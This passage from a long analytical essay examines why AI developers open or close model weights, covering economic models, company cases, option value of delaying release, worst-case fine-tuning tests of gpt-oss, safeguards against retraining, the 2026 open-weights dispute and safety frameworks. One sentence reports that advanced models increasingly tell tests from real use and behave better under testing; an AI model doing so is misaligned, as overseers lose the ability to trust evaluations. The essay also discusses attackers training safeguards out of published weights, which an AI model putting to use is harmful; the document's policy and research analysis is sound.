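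The effect of the rule depends on how good the model is. If the model is weak, a suitable penalty can make both companies better off. It pushes the generalist to open up the model, the specialist then improves it, and there is more revenue to share. If the model is strong, the rule can still lead to more openness and improvement, but the specialist gains at the generalist's expense.

If the penalty is too small for the openness required, the generalist pays it and stays closed, which leaves both companies worse off and the model no more open. If the penalty and the requirement are both very high, the generalist may not release the model at all. The penalty needed to get the generalist to open its model rises with the model's strength. A rule that keeps an early model open could therefore fail to open a more powerful successor, because the generalist would pay the penalty instead.

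### What the models leave out

Neither formal model includes anyone who uses AI to hurt people. Xu and colleagues say a full policy evaluation would have to include safety benefits, and Qiu and colleagues say a regulator would need to consider safety risks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) does include danger, by examining how long withholding a model's weights would delay each of the actors who want them.

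These models also leave out politics, apart from the regulator. They include no government that wants domestic companies to publish weights, distrusts foreign AI models or orders a company to take an AI model offline. All of these have affected real developers, and any of them could make a release worthwhile even when the calculations above imply that it isn't.

The formal models also end after the second period, so they capture little about trust. A developer that disappoints its users then has no third model to sell them. Real developers do, and users who feel cheated by one closure may hesitate to build on the next free model. But a developer that expects to release many more models may gain more from outsiders' work on the first.

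Jamison and Yu do allow for successive generations of models. Using data from Hugging Face, they estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They conclude that developers must expect to gain later, when lessons from outsiders' work improve their next models and attract more users.

This estimate depends on the assumption that developers choose the most profitable level of openness. Jamison and Yu did not observe the later gains, but calculated how large they would have to be to justify what the developers did. If a company published a model for political reasons or misjudged the market, their method would attribute the decision to expected future profit.

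The theories still lead to predictions that real cases could contradict. If a developer closes its models to charge dependent users, it should do so when its new model is well ahead of both its own older open models and those of its rivals. It should be more willing to publish again when that lead shrinks. If free models mainly serve to complement a company's other products, companies with large businesses elsewhere should keep publishing longest and become more cautious once they sell access to the models themselves.

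If developers were instead opening models to reassure customers, they would promise open weights when customers were worried about depending on one supplier, and their licences would let other hosts compete. Qiu and colleagues' model implies that companies will generally keep their strongest models closed and open weaker ones.

The predictions of Xu and colleagues are the hardest to check, because nobody has measured *k*. The researchers suggest giving similar teams different amounts of practice with one developer's model, then having each team adapt either that model or a rival's to the same standard. If practice cut the cost of adapting the familiar model but not the rival's, the learning would be specific to one developer, as their theory requires.

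## What the cases show about motives

The formal models show when closing can pay, but a developer that closes at a profitable moment may have acted for some other reason. People who discuss these cases usually offer one of five explanations, and each leads to different predictions:

- The developer wants to win users and then charge them. It should close once many people depend on its free product, and it should make moving to the paid one easy.
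- It opens when it is behind and closes when it is ahead. Its policy should follow its position in the market, so it should reopen if it loses its lead.
- Training has become too expensive to give the results away. The costliest models should close first, and companies with other income should stay open longer.
- The models have become dangerous. The developer should withhold the most harmful ones even if they would earn little, and publish them if the danger proves small.
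- It is reacting to rivals and governments. Its policy should change in either direction soon after something happens outside the company.

### The cases side by side

For Alibaba, the table covers only the Max flagships, which it opened in August 2026 and closed again in November.

| Case | Position when opening | Position when closing | Public reason for closing | Private evidence | Reopened? |
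|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | New, behind Google | Leader, with GPT-3 | Safety, revenue, ease of use | 2016 emails about danger and recruitment | Partly, with weaker models |
| Meta | Behind OpenAI | Fourth on one index | Safety; later, a laboratory still starting up | Press reports of internal talks | Yes, with a small model and a former flagship |
| Alibaba | Just behind Kimi K3 | First on 4 of 16 tests | None | None known | Not the flagship |
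| Mistral | New start-up | Behind OpenAI | Commercial interests | Investor memo, soon public | Yes, including its flagship |
| Stability AI | Best-known open image model | Short of money | Competitiveness alongside openness | Leaked figures showing heavy losses | Partly, free for small companies |
| MongoDB, HashiCorp | Newcomers | Established | Others selling their software | None known | No |
| Elastic, Redis | Newcomers | Established | Cloud companies selling their software | None known | Yes, under the AGPL |
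| Android | Newcomer to phones | Dominant | Compatibility, simpler development | None known | No |
| Twitter | Newcomer | Established in 2012, losing money in 2023 | Consistency; later, bots | None known | No |
| Facebook | Smaller than MySpace | Dominant | Privacy | 2012 emails about revenue and rivals | No |

Nearly every company was small or behind when it opened, but most companies start that way, so this is weak evidence for any explanation. Their positions when they closed are more informative. The software and platform companies had all become established by then, but among the AI developers only OpenAI was clearly in the lead.

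### Closing without a lead

Muse Spark does not fit well with the idea that developers close their models when they are ahead, because three other models scored higher on one index when Meta withheld its weights. But all three were closed, so no downloadable model scored higher. Perhaps a developer closes a model when it is better than anything customers can get for free.

Moonshot's record contradicts that version too. When Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale on 23 October 2026, it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no open-weight model had come so close to the frontier before. Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release the next day. The model was much weaker on some tests, scoring 39.4 on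 very hard academic questions where a closed model scored 65.8, according to the Korean summary *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026). It was still better than any other model people could download.

Less than two weeks later, Alibaba did the opposite and withheld a model that did not lead. Qwen4-Max came first on four of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba published for it, and Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led on the other 12, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*.

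Muse Spark does not fit the idea that developers win users and then charge them very well either. Llama's users had been leaving for Qwen for over a year, and those who remained could not easily move to Muse Spark, since Meta had rebuilt the architecture and at first gave API access only to selected partners. A company trying to profit from loyal users would have acted sooner and had something to sell them. Alibaba's Wan video models fit much better, because Alibaba closed them after they became popular. Twitter also fits, though its new owner imposed the charges in 2023, 17 years after the API opened.

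### The best model stays on sale

Meta published Muse Spark Open three days after it launched the stronger Muse Wonder as a closed model. In the post announcing the open model, Meta wrote that "we want everyone to have access to the best models", although its best model was available only through Meta.

The obvious explanation is that Meta was protecting sales, though it may not have had many. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, a newsletter by a technology analyst, argues that Meta makes no money directly from either model and has no cloud business or enterprise sales force to sell Muse Wonder. The claim that it makes no money is probably too strong, since Meta charges programmers for its API. If Patience is broadly right, Meta was protecting a business it hoped to build.

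Other companies with a closed product have made similar choices. Christopher Foster lists nine major open releases up to August 2025 and classes six as their developers' leading models. The other three came from companies that were selling better models. Google and OpenAI released lightweight models, and xAI released an old one, Grok-1. Foster counts Alibaba's Qwen1.5 among the six leading models, but Alibaba was already keeping a larger one closed in 2024, according to 腾讯科技's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*.

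Having a stronger model of its own to sell is a better predictor of whether a company will publish a model than its position relative to its rivals. Alibaba and Mistral are exceptions. They published Qwen3.8-Max and Large 4 while these were their best models, and both relied on their licences to protect some of their income.

### Cost and danger

Rising training costs help explain why developers need income, especially Stability, which was running out of money, but they explain much less about which models a company closes. OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed at 175 billion weights, while Moonshot, Alibaba and Mistral have since published models with a trillion or more. Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max both have 2.4 trillion weights, and Alibaba opened one and closed the other within about three months. Their training budgets may have differed, but Alibaba has not said that cost was the reason.

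Concern about danger best explains why OpenAI held back GPT-2, since it was not selling the model. More recently, developers have tried to make models safer to publish instead of withholding them. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from parts of K3.1 Pro's training so that it could release the weights. Its score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent, but the model was still very capable. Alibaba took a similar step with Qwen4-Max but kept the weights private, and it did not cite danger as the reason.

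### Rivals and governments

Pressure from rivals explains the reopenings better than the closures. OpenAI and Mistral both turned back towards open weights after DeepSeek published R1. Days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Alibaba promised to open Qwen3.8. Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, announced an open release in the same week that Alibaba set a date for its own. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, attributed both plans to a wish to cut costs and remove barriers for developers. An open release can have those benefits and also help a company compete with a rival.

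This explanation is also the easiest to fit to the facts afterwards. Companies published major open models every few weeks in the second half of 2026, so any change of policy was likely to come soon after a rival's release. For example, Alibaba opened its flagship about two weeks after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, but closed its next flagship soon after Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro.

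Government pressure is even harder to trace. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, thought the reaction was overblown because open-source technology would get automatic approval. If Alibaba expected the proposal to become law, automatic approval would have been a reason to publish Qwen4-Max. Brand and Lambert also report that the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement, so publishing weights does not protect a Chinese developer from such restrictions.

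Government action mattered more visibly to Mistral, which promoted open weights to customers worried by the Fable 5 shutdown.

### Developers that never closed, and one that never opened

The table includes only cases in which a company opened something and later restricted it. Looking at these cases alone will make closing seem inevitable, so developers with steadier policies are a useful comparison.

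Moonshot went from closed to open. It launched its Kimi chatbot as a closed service in October 2023 and began publishing its main models with Kimi K2 in July 2025. It has since released the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro as promised, each after a short period of exclusive sales. Its popularity has not yet led it to close its models, although its licence lets it claim a share of the income of large companies that host them.

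DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, has published its main models since 2023. On 3 December 2026 it posted rules on when it would stop. The policy repeats DeepSeek's commitment to open weights and covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). DeepSeek would rate a model separately in each area:

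- If the model is weaker than the best existing open-weight model, DeepSeek can publish it after routine tests.
- If it matches or beats the best open-weight model but not the global frontier, DeepSeek must do further analysis before deciding.
- If it reaches the frontier, DeepSeek must keep the weights private unless it can document a sufficient margin of safety.

DeepSeek had taken the document off its website by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), so it is unclear whether these rules are in force.

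Under such rules, a dangerous model would often also offer a commercial advantage, because a model at the frontier of cyberattack capability is probably also valuable to programmers. But the separate ratings could help outsiders distinguish safety motives from commercial ones. If DeepSeek withheld a model that led at office work but lagged in all four dangerous areas, its safety policy would not explain the decision.

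The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, publishes more than either company. It released its first OLMo language model in February 2024 with the training data and code, and did the same with Olmo 3 in November 2025. It does not depend on selling access to its models, so it loses little by publishing them. It relies instead on funders, including the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, which sells the chips that such models run on. In August 2025 the two together committed $152 million to the institute's open models.

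Anthropic has never published the weights of its Claude models. In 2023 it wrote that it generally did not publish research that would make AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It had finished a first version of Claude in spring 2022 but held it back for safety research. It has also postponed the start of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards, Guancha (观察者网) reports. These delays probably cost it sales, which makes its concern about safety more believable.

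But keeping Claude closed also suits Anthropic commercially. Its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Patience. Anthropic has always kept its models closed, so outsiders have no change in policy to compare with events and cannot tell from its record whether it would still keep the models closed if they were harmless.

These developers show that a company can win users with open models and keep publishing them, or win users without ever releasing one. Starting with open models also does not guarantee a following. Foster's list includes Bloom, from a research project led by Hugging Face, and Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates. Neither attracted nearly as many developers as Llama, and people seldom mention them in arguments about developers that later closed their models.

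### Forking code and continuing a model

The software cases suggest that users can punish a company for closing software it had opened, as Redis found when its outside contributors left for Valkey, a fork of Redis. AI developers have less to fear from forks.

Programmers who fork a database have all the code they need to improve it. One can fix a fault while another adds a feature, and the next version includes both. About 30 regular contributors were enough for Valkey. People who download a model usually lack the training data and recipe, and their improvements rarely build on one another. Qwen's many derivatives are mostly separate versions for different purposes, and nobody can simply combine them into a better general model.

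A skilled outside team could make some improvements to a published model for far less than the model cost to build, as Harvey did with Kimi K3. DeepSeek said in 2025 that turning its V3 base model into the reasoning model R1 cost about $294,000 in computing, compared with about $5.6 million for V3's final training run. Neither figure includes salaries or all the earlier experiments.

But outsiders can only start from what the developer published. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro mostly by giving K3's base model much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. It also removed the cybersecurity data from an earlier stage of training, so it apparently did more than continue from the finished K3. An outsider with only K3's final weights could not repeat that step. Once the base model is out of date, somebody also has to pay to train a new one.

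After Meta stopped publishing Llama models, developers moved to Qwen and other model families, and no group of volunteers produced a Llama 5. The closest AI equivalent to a hostile fork is Black Forest Labs, which had to train a new image model from scratch. An AI developer that closes its models therefore has more reason to worry about rival open models than about its own old weights. If those rivals close their models too, users have much less power than Redis's contributors had.

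### Planned, foreseeable or profitable

Whether a developer planned to close its models and whether it benefited from closing them are separate questions that need different evidence. Critics often treat the closure itself as proof of a plan, and the plan as proof that the developer benefited.

Mistral is the clearest case of a plan, because its founders set it out in their memo to investors. OpenAI is a weaker case. In the 2016 emails, a founder expected the company to share less as AI became dangerous, but nobody proposed giving models away to build a paying audience. Facebook's leaders discussed charging for data more than a year before they announced restrictions, but those discussions took place five years after the platform opened. HashiCorp's contributor agreement is evidence that the company had the power to relicense, but not that it planned to. There is no good evidence that Meta,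 Elastic or Redis had a plan when they opened.

Several of the closures were foreseeable. Mistral's memo became public before its first model came out, OpenAI warned in its 2018 charter that it expected to publish less, and Zuckerberg said in interviews that Meta might stop releasing models openly. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed should have surprised few people, because all its Max models before Qwen3.8 were closed too. Users of Elastic and Redis had much better grounds for complaint, since both companies had promised in writing never to make the license change they later made. Developers of Twitter apps knew the company was hostile to them, but it didn't tell them in advance when it would cut them off.

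Profit is the hardest of the three to establish, because nobody can see what the same company would have earned by staying open. OpenAI is the most likely example. It built a very large business on closed models, but most of its customers came for ChatGPT, and there is little sign that its earlier release of GPT-2 attracted them. Anthropic built a comparable business without releasing open models first. Stability charged fees but still needed a rescue, and RedMonk found no clear rise in revenue growth after software companies relicensed.

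Open models from other developers also limit what a developer gains by closing its own. Patience argues that open models can hold down prices even with a small market share, because customers can threaten to switch to them. Alibaba, for example, cut its price when it closed Qwen4-Max.

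## Deciding on a release that cannot be recalled

Concern about danger explains few of the closures so far, but a developer with that concern must act on it before publishing a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could not withdraw the copies, force users to update or see how they were using the model.

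Because outsiders can also train the safeguards out of published weights, Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by the most dangerous version a well-equipped outsider could make. They would also set a lower threshold for "too dangerous" than for a closed model. If a model proves dangerous after release, they can suggest only measures outside the model, such as strengthening the systems that attackers might target.

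### The value of waiting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of choice in 1974, when they wrote about whether to develop a natural area that could not be restored. They argued that if waiting will bring better information, acting now has an extra disadvantage, because it gives up the chance to use that information. This holds even for people who do not mind taking risks. The gain from keeping the choice open is called option value.

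Suppose publishing a model's weights brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 5 per cent chance that the model has a hidden danger that would do 300 worth of harm in total once the weights were public. Waiting one period would reveal whether the danger exists.

If the developer publishes now, the benefits are 20 and the expected harm is 15 (5 per cent of 300), so publishing is worth 5. If it waits, it loses the first period's benefits but publishes only if the model is safe. The chance of that is 95 per cent and the remaining benefits are 10, so waiting is worth 9.5.

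Waiting is worth 4.5 more than publishing now, even though publishing now would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test with a net benefit of 5. With these benefits and costs, waiting is the better choice whenever the chance of a hidden danger is above about 3.4 per cent.

The developer may weigh the choice differently, because most of the 300 would fall on other people. If it counted only its own gains and losses, it would publish sooner. But it can also sell access to the model while it waits. If those sales were worth 4 in the first period, waiting would be worth 13.5. Delayed opening can therefore suit both a cautious developer and a commercial one.

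On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model's most sensitive abilities. Z.AI wrote on the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, that these abilities had "developed faster than we expected". It had built GLM-5.3 by further training the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the new version scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting flaws.

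Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Concordia wrote its risk framework with Z.AI, so he is not a neutral observer. Outside China, OpenAI had spread the release of GPT-2 over nine months in 2019.

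Z.AI also published a list of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source programs. In Arrow and Fisher's argument, waiting helps only by providing information. But if software makers use the time to fix flaws, waiting also reduces the harm a release can do.

### When waiting gains little

Waiting is worth much less if the developer learns little from it. Suppose testing would reveal the danger, if it exists, only half the time. The 95 per cent chance that the model is safe still contributes 9.5 to the value of waiting. But there is now a 2.5 per cent chance that the danger exists and the tests miss it. The developer would then publish, gaining 10 and causing 300 of harm, which reduces the value of waiting by 7.25 to 2.25. That is less than the 5 from publishing now. The tests would have to reveal an existing danger more than about 69 per cent of the time for waiting to be the better choice.

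A developer can learn a lot by giving experts early access and watching how customers use a hosted version, but very little by simply keeping the files on its servers. Tests are also becoming less reliable. Tse and colleagues warn that the most advanced models increasingly tell tests from real use, so a model may behave better during testing than afterwards.

Waiting also achieves less if a rival is going to publish an equally capable model anyway. People who wanted to misuse the developer's model could use the rival's instead, so withholding the first would prevent little harm. The decision then depends on the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already pose. If the release adds no risk, publishing now is worth the full 20 and waiting is worth at most 10. If waiting would provide perfect information, the developer should still wait if its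 own release would add more than 210 of the possible 300 in harm.

The argument that a rival will publish anyway is easy to abuse, because the rival may be reasoning the same way. Two developers that each expect the other to publish will both publish, even if each would have waited had it trusted the other to wait.

Small increases in risk can also add up across releases. If ten releases in a row each made attackers 10 per cent more capable, attackers would become about 2.6 times as capable (1.1^10), although no single release looked alarming. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the accumulated risk regularly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may also be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

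### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to measure how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would change. They therefore trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

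They compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" in both fields. A model is rated "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, the altered model on average did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the DeepSeek model with web access. The unaltered gpt-oss was less of an advance, because on most tests an existing open-weight model already scored about as well.

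The extra training hardly helped in cybersecurity, where every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. None of the models tested could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add little, if anything, to the biological capabilities available to the public. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that even the altered model did not reach High, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The results contributed to the decision to publish.

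OpenAI was judging its own product, but it compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models in a way that put gpt-oss in a worse light. The researchers gave only gpt-oss the extra training, so they probably overstated how much it added to what the other models could already do. However, they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, since they used fairly small sets of training examples and simple tools.

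A published model as capable as o3 is more dangerous than o3, because OpenAI can cut off someone who misuses o3. The margin below the High threshold was also narrow, because OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product it launched that July, as High in biology.

Wallace and colleagues also worried that small additions could build up over a series of releases, and expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release.

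### How much warning closed models give

Closed models usually gain new abilities first. Their developers can watch for misuse and warn others, who then have roughly as long to prepare as an open-weight model takes to catch up.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the overall index kept by Epoch AI, a research group. Its previous estimate was three months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. According to FutureSearch, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the best closed models.

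The lag in cybersecurity matters more for safety than the overall lag. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The three organizations use different tests, so Epoch's higher figure does not show that the gap has widened since AISI measured it.

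Four to seven months may be enough to fix many of the software flaws a new model can find, but it is far too short to prepare for a new disease. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a statement published by the company that defending against engineered viruses would take years even in the best case, and gave the US programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines as an example.

The warning is also useful only if closed developers look for misuse and tell others what they find. There would be no warning if an open-weight model were the first to reach a dangerous ability. Open-weight models have not overtaken closed ones on the broad indexes, but Z.AI was surprised by how quickly GLM-5.3 improved, so a developer may not know that its next model will be the first to reach such an ability.

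### Safeguards that survive retraining

If safeguards survived retraining, developers would have less reason to wait. Researchers have tried training finished models to resist later changes, and often report that their methods withstand thousands of training examples or more. But when other teams attacked these methods, the best lasted only several hundred steps of retraining, according to Casper and colleagues. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure. Methods that last longer tend to make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

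Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better, because retraining cannot bring back what a model never learned. Casper and colleagues cite filtered models that withstood thousands of steps of retraining. One filtering method used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model, but it removed many harmless documents.

Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of knowledge, such as material on biological threats. It does much less to preserve tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. Its value in cybersecurity is uncertain because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A filtered model can also use dangerous information it gets from elsewhere.

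OpenAI cut several biology-related sets of training data for gpt-oss by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found the model no weaker at biology than o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without those cuts. Casper and colleagues suspect that the results depend heavily on how the filtering is done. Developers rarely publish how much data they remove, so outsiders cannot easily tell why one attempt worked and another did not.

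Casper and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows whether any safeguard, even a durable one, can make misuse substantially harder, and that thousands of steps of retraining can still be quick and cheap. Amodei considers some newer work promising, including joint research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separate modules.

Other researchers are looking for options between hosting a model and publishing it. A developer could give users most of the model and keep the rest on its own servers, but this slows the model down, and users may be able to reconstruct the missing part. It could also encrypt the weights before releasing them, so that they work only with the developer's cooperation. Existing methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, whereas Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion.

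### The dispute of July and August 2026

The launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made these questions a political dispute. Afterward, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei had argued that open-weight models are harder to keep safe. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

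On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They accepted that developers lose control of published weights, but argued that defenders need models as good as those attackers use, and that outsiders can find and fix more faults in models they can examine. They wrote that closed models can also fail, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They asked the US government to avoid premature restrictions.

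Many signatories, such as Nvidia and Hugging Face, had a commercial interest in open models. The letter's security argument covers only cyberattacks and does not mention biology, where finding a weakness does not quickly lead to a fix.

OpenAI and Google signed the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only major American developer that had not. Constantin pointed out that Anthropic had made much the same argument on its own behalf in June, when the government switched off Fable 5.

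Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals or hostile governments. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones from start-ups and universities. He also called for tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training on a stronger model's output).

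Amodei disagreed with the signatories about defence. He thought it at least as likely that wide access would help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology, and wanted each model tested to settle the question. His proposal is close to Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, since testing before release gives the developer information while they can still act on it. But it leaves open how reliable the tests are and what result should stop a release.

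The technology blog Techdirt (2026) considered Amodei's proposals self-serving. It argued that if tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. It also warned that compulsory tests could turn into paperwork that only the largest companies can afford.

The first objection is right about misuse, but Amodei had given a different reason for the crackdown. He feared that distillation would help authoritarian governments catch up with the United States in AI, whether or not anyone published the weights. The objection about cost is stronger. Exempting less capable models would help small developers only until they built a more capable one. After that, the effect would depend on how expensive and difficult the law made the tests.

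Techdirt also argued that openness has led to faster repairs in software, and that Amodei offered little evidence that AI would be different. The comparison works reasonably well for flaws that a model helps find in other programs, because their makers can issue a fix. It works less well for faults in the model itself, because people who want to misuse the model will keep the faulty version.

In his August essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argued that concentrated control of AI is the greater danger. He wrote that if only one person had a superhuman hacking system, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to secure their own systems. As in his 2024 letter, he expected defenders to have more computing power, and added that they would sometimes have better models too. He also objected, as he did again in September, to laboratories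 keeping their strongest models to themselves, because nothing could then check them.

Zuckerberg did not want tests to hold up releases, and warned that even a month's delay could make the United States lose its lead. He proposed that laboratories share unfinished versions of new models with the government so it could strengthen important systems before the public got access. This would bring some of the benefit of waiting without a formal delay, though it would help more against cyberattacks than against disease.

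He was less sure about biology. He wrote that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples emerge. That plan is workable for a hosted model, but with published weights the adjustment would apply only to later models, and the one that caused the harm would stay in circulation.

*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that critics of the essay disagreed about openness. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, noted that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open AI is important for defence, but said that if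 everyone used Meta's systems, only Meta would benefit.

A week after the essay, and three days after Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned publicly about open-weight models that are nearly as good at hacking as the best available models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI had signed the letter defending open weights less than a month earlier. The two positions are compatible because a company can oppose a general ban and still think some models are too dangerous to publish.

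Zuckerberg's concern about concentration is also relevant to the value of waiting. The example above assumes that a delay loses only one period's benefits. But if long delays or strict rules drove open developers out of business, a few companies could gain a hold on AI that would be hard to break later, because repealing the rules would not easily bring back the companies that had closed.

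## Which safety promises can be believed

Much of what developers proposed in the summer of 2026 depended on them keeping their word. They said they would test models before publishing them, hold back dangerous ones and keep publishing others. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling examined what makes people believe a promise. He noted that companies have a legal right to be sued. This right helps them borrow money, because lenders can go to court to make them repay.

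Schelling also imagined a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim will gladly promise to keep quiet, but he will have no reason to keep that promise once he is free. Schelling's solution was for the victim to give the kidnapper something to blackmail him with, so that the victim would have a strong reason to stay quiet after his release.

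A developer's promise can be judged in the same way, by asking what the developer would lose by breaking it and who would notice.

### Withholding models above a danger threshold

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the frameworks' thresholds. All such frameworks define their thresholds in advance, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Setting thresholds in advance helps because a company that has just spent heavily on a model will be tempted to conclude that the model is safe.

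Meta (2025) published its first framework in February 2025. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, came out on 8 April 2026, the same day as Muse Spark. Both have three risk levels, based on how much a model would help with a "threat scenario", such as a small group with little skill succeeding at the laboratory work needed for a biological weapon.

| Risk level | Rule in February 2025 | Rule in April 2026 |
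|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Release | Deploy |
| High | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | Stop development until adequate safeguards exist | Continue development only if the risk is acceptable |

The rules changed less than the weaker-sounding new wording suggests. Under the 2025 version, Meta could already release a high-risk model once it had reduced the risk to moderate. The new version is also stricter in one respect. Both versions cover only "net new" harms, meaning harms that people could not already cause with existing tools. In 2025, those tools could include other companies' AI models. If a rival had published a model that helped people make weapons, Meta could have argued that an equally dangerous model of its own added nothing new. The 2026 version sets the baseline at what people could do without general-purpose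 AI, so Meta can no longer make that argument.

OpenAI openly gave itself a similar exception. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change and judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk. Judging a release by its marginal risk can be reasonable, but it lets the least careful developer weaken everyone else's promises.

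Under Meta's 2026 framework, either the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, or the Director of Alignment and Risk, whom he supervises, decides whether to deploy a model. Wang also runs the laboratory that builds the models, so he is judging his own product. If he were too lenient, Meta would gain a release and might lose nothing until somebody misused the model.

Outsiders can test the weights once Meta publishes them, but they would struggle to prove that Meta had broken its rules. Meta keeps the details of its threat scenarios secret for security reasons, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one.

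The 2026 version does contain some numbers. A model stays at the moderate level for hacking if, given ten tries at each puzzle, it solves fewer than 75 per cent of the simple puzzles in every category. If it solves 75 per cent or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and will not deploy it before testing it on more realistic attacks.

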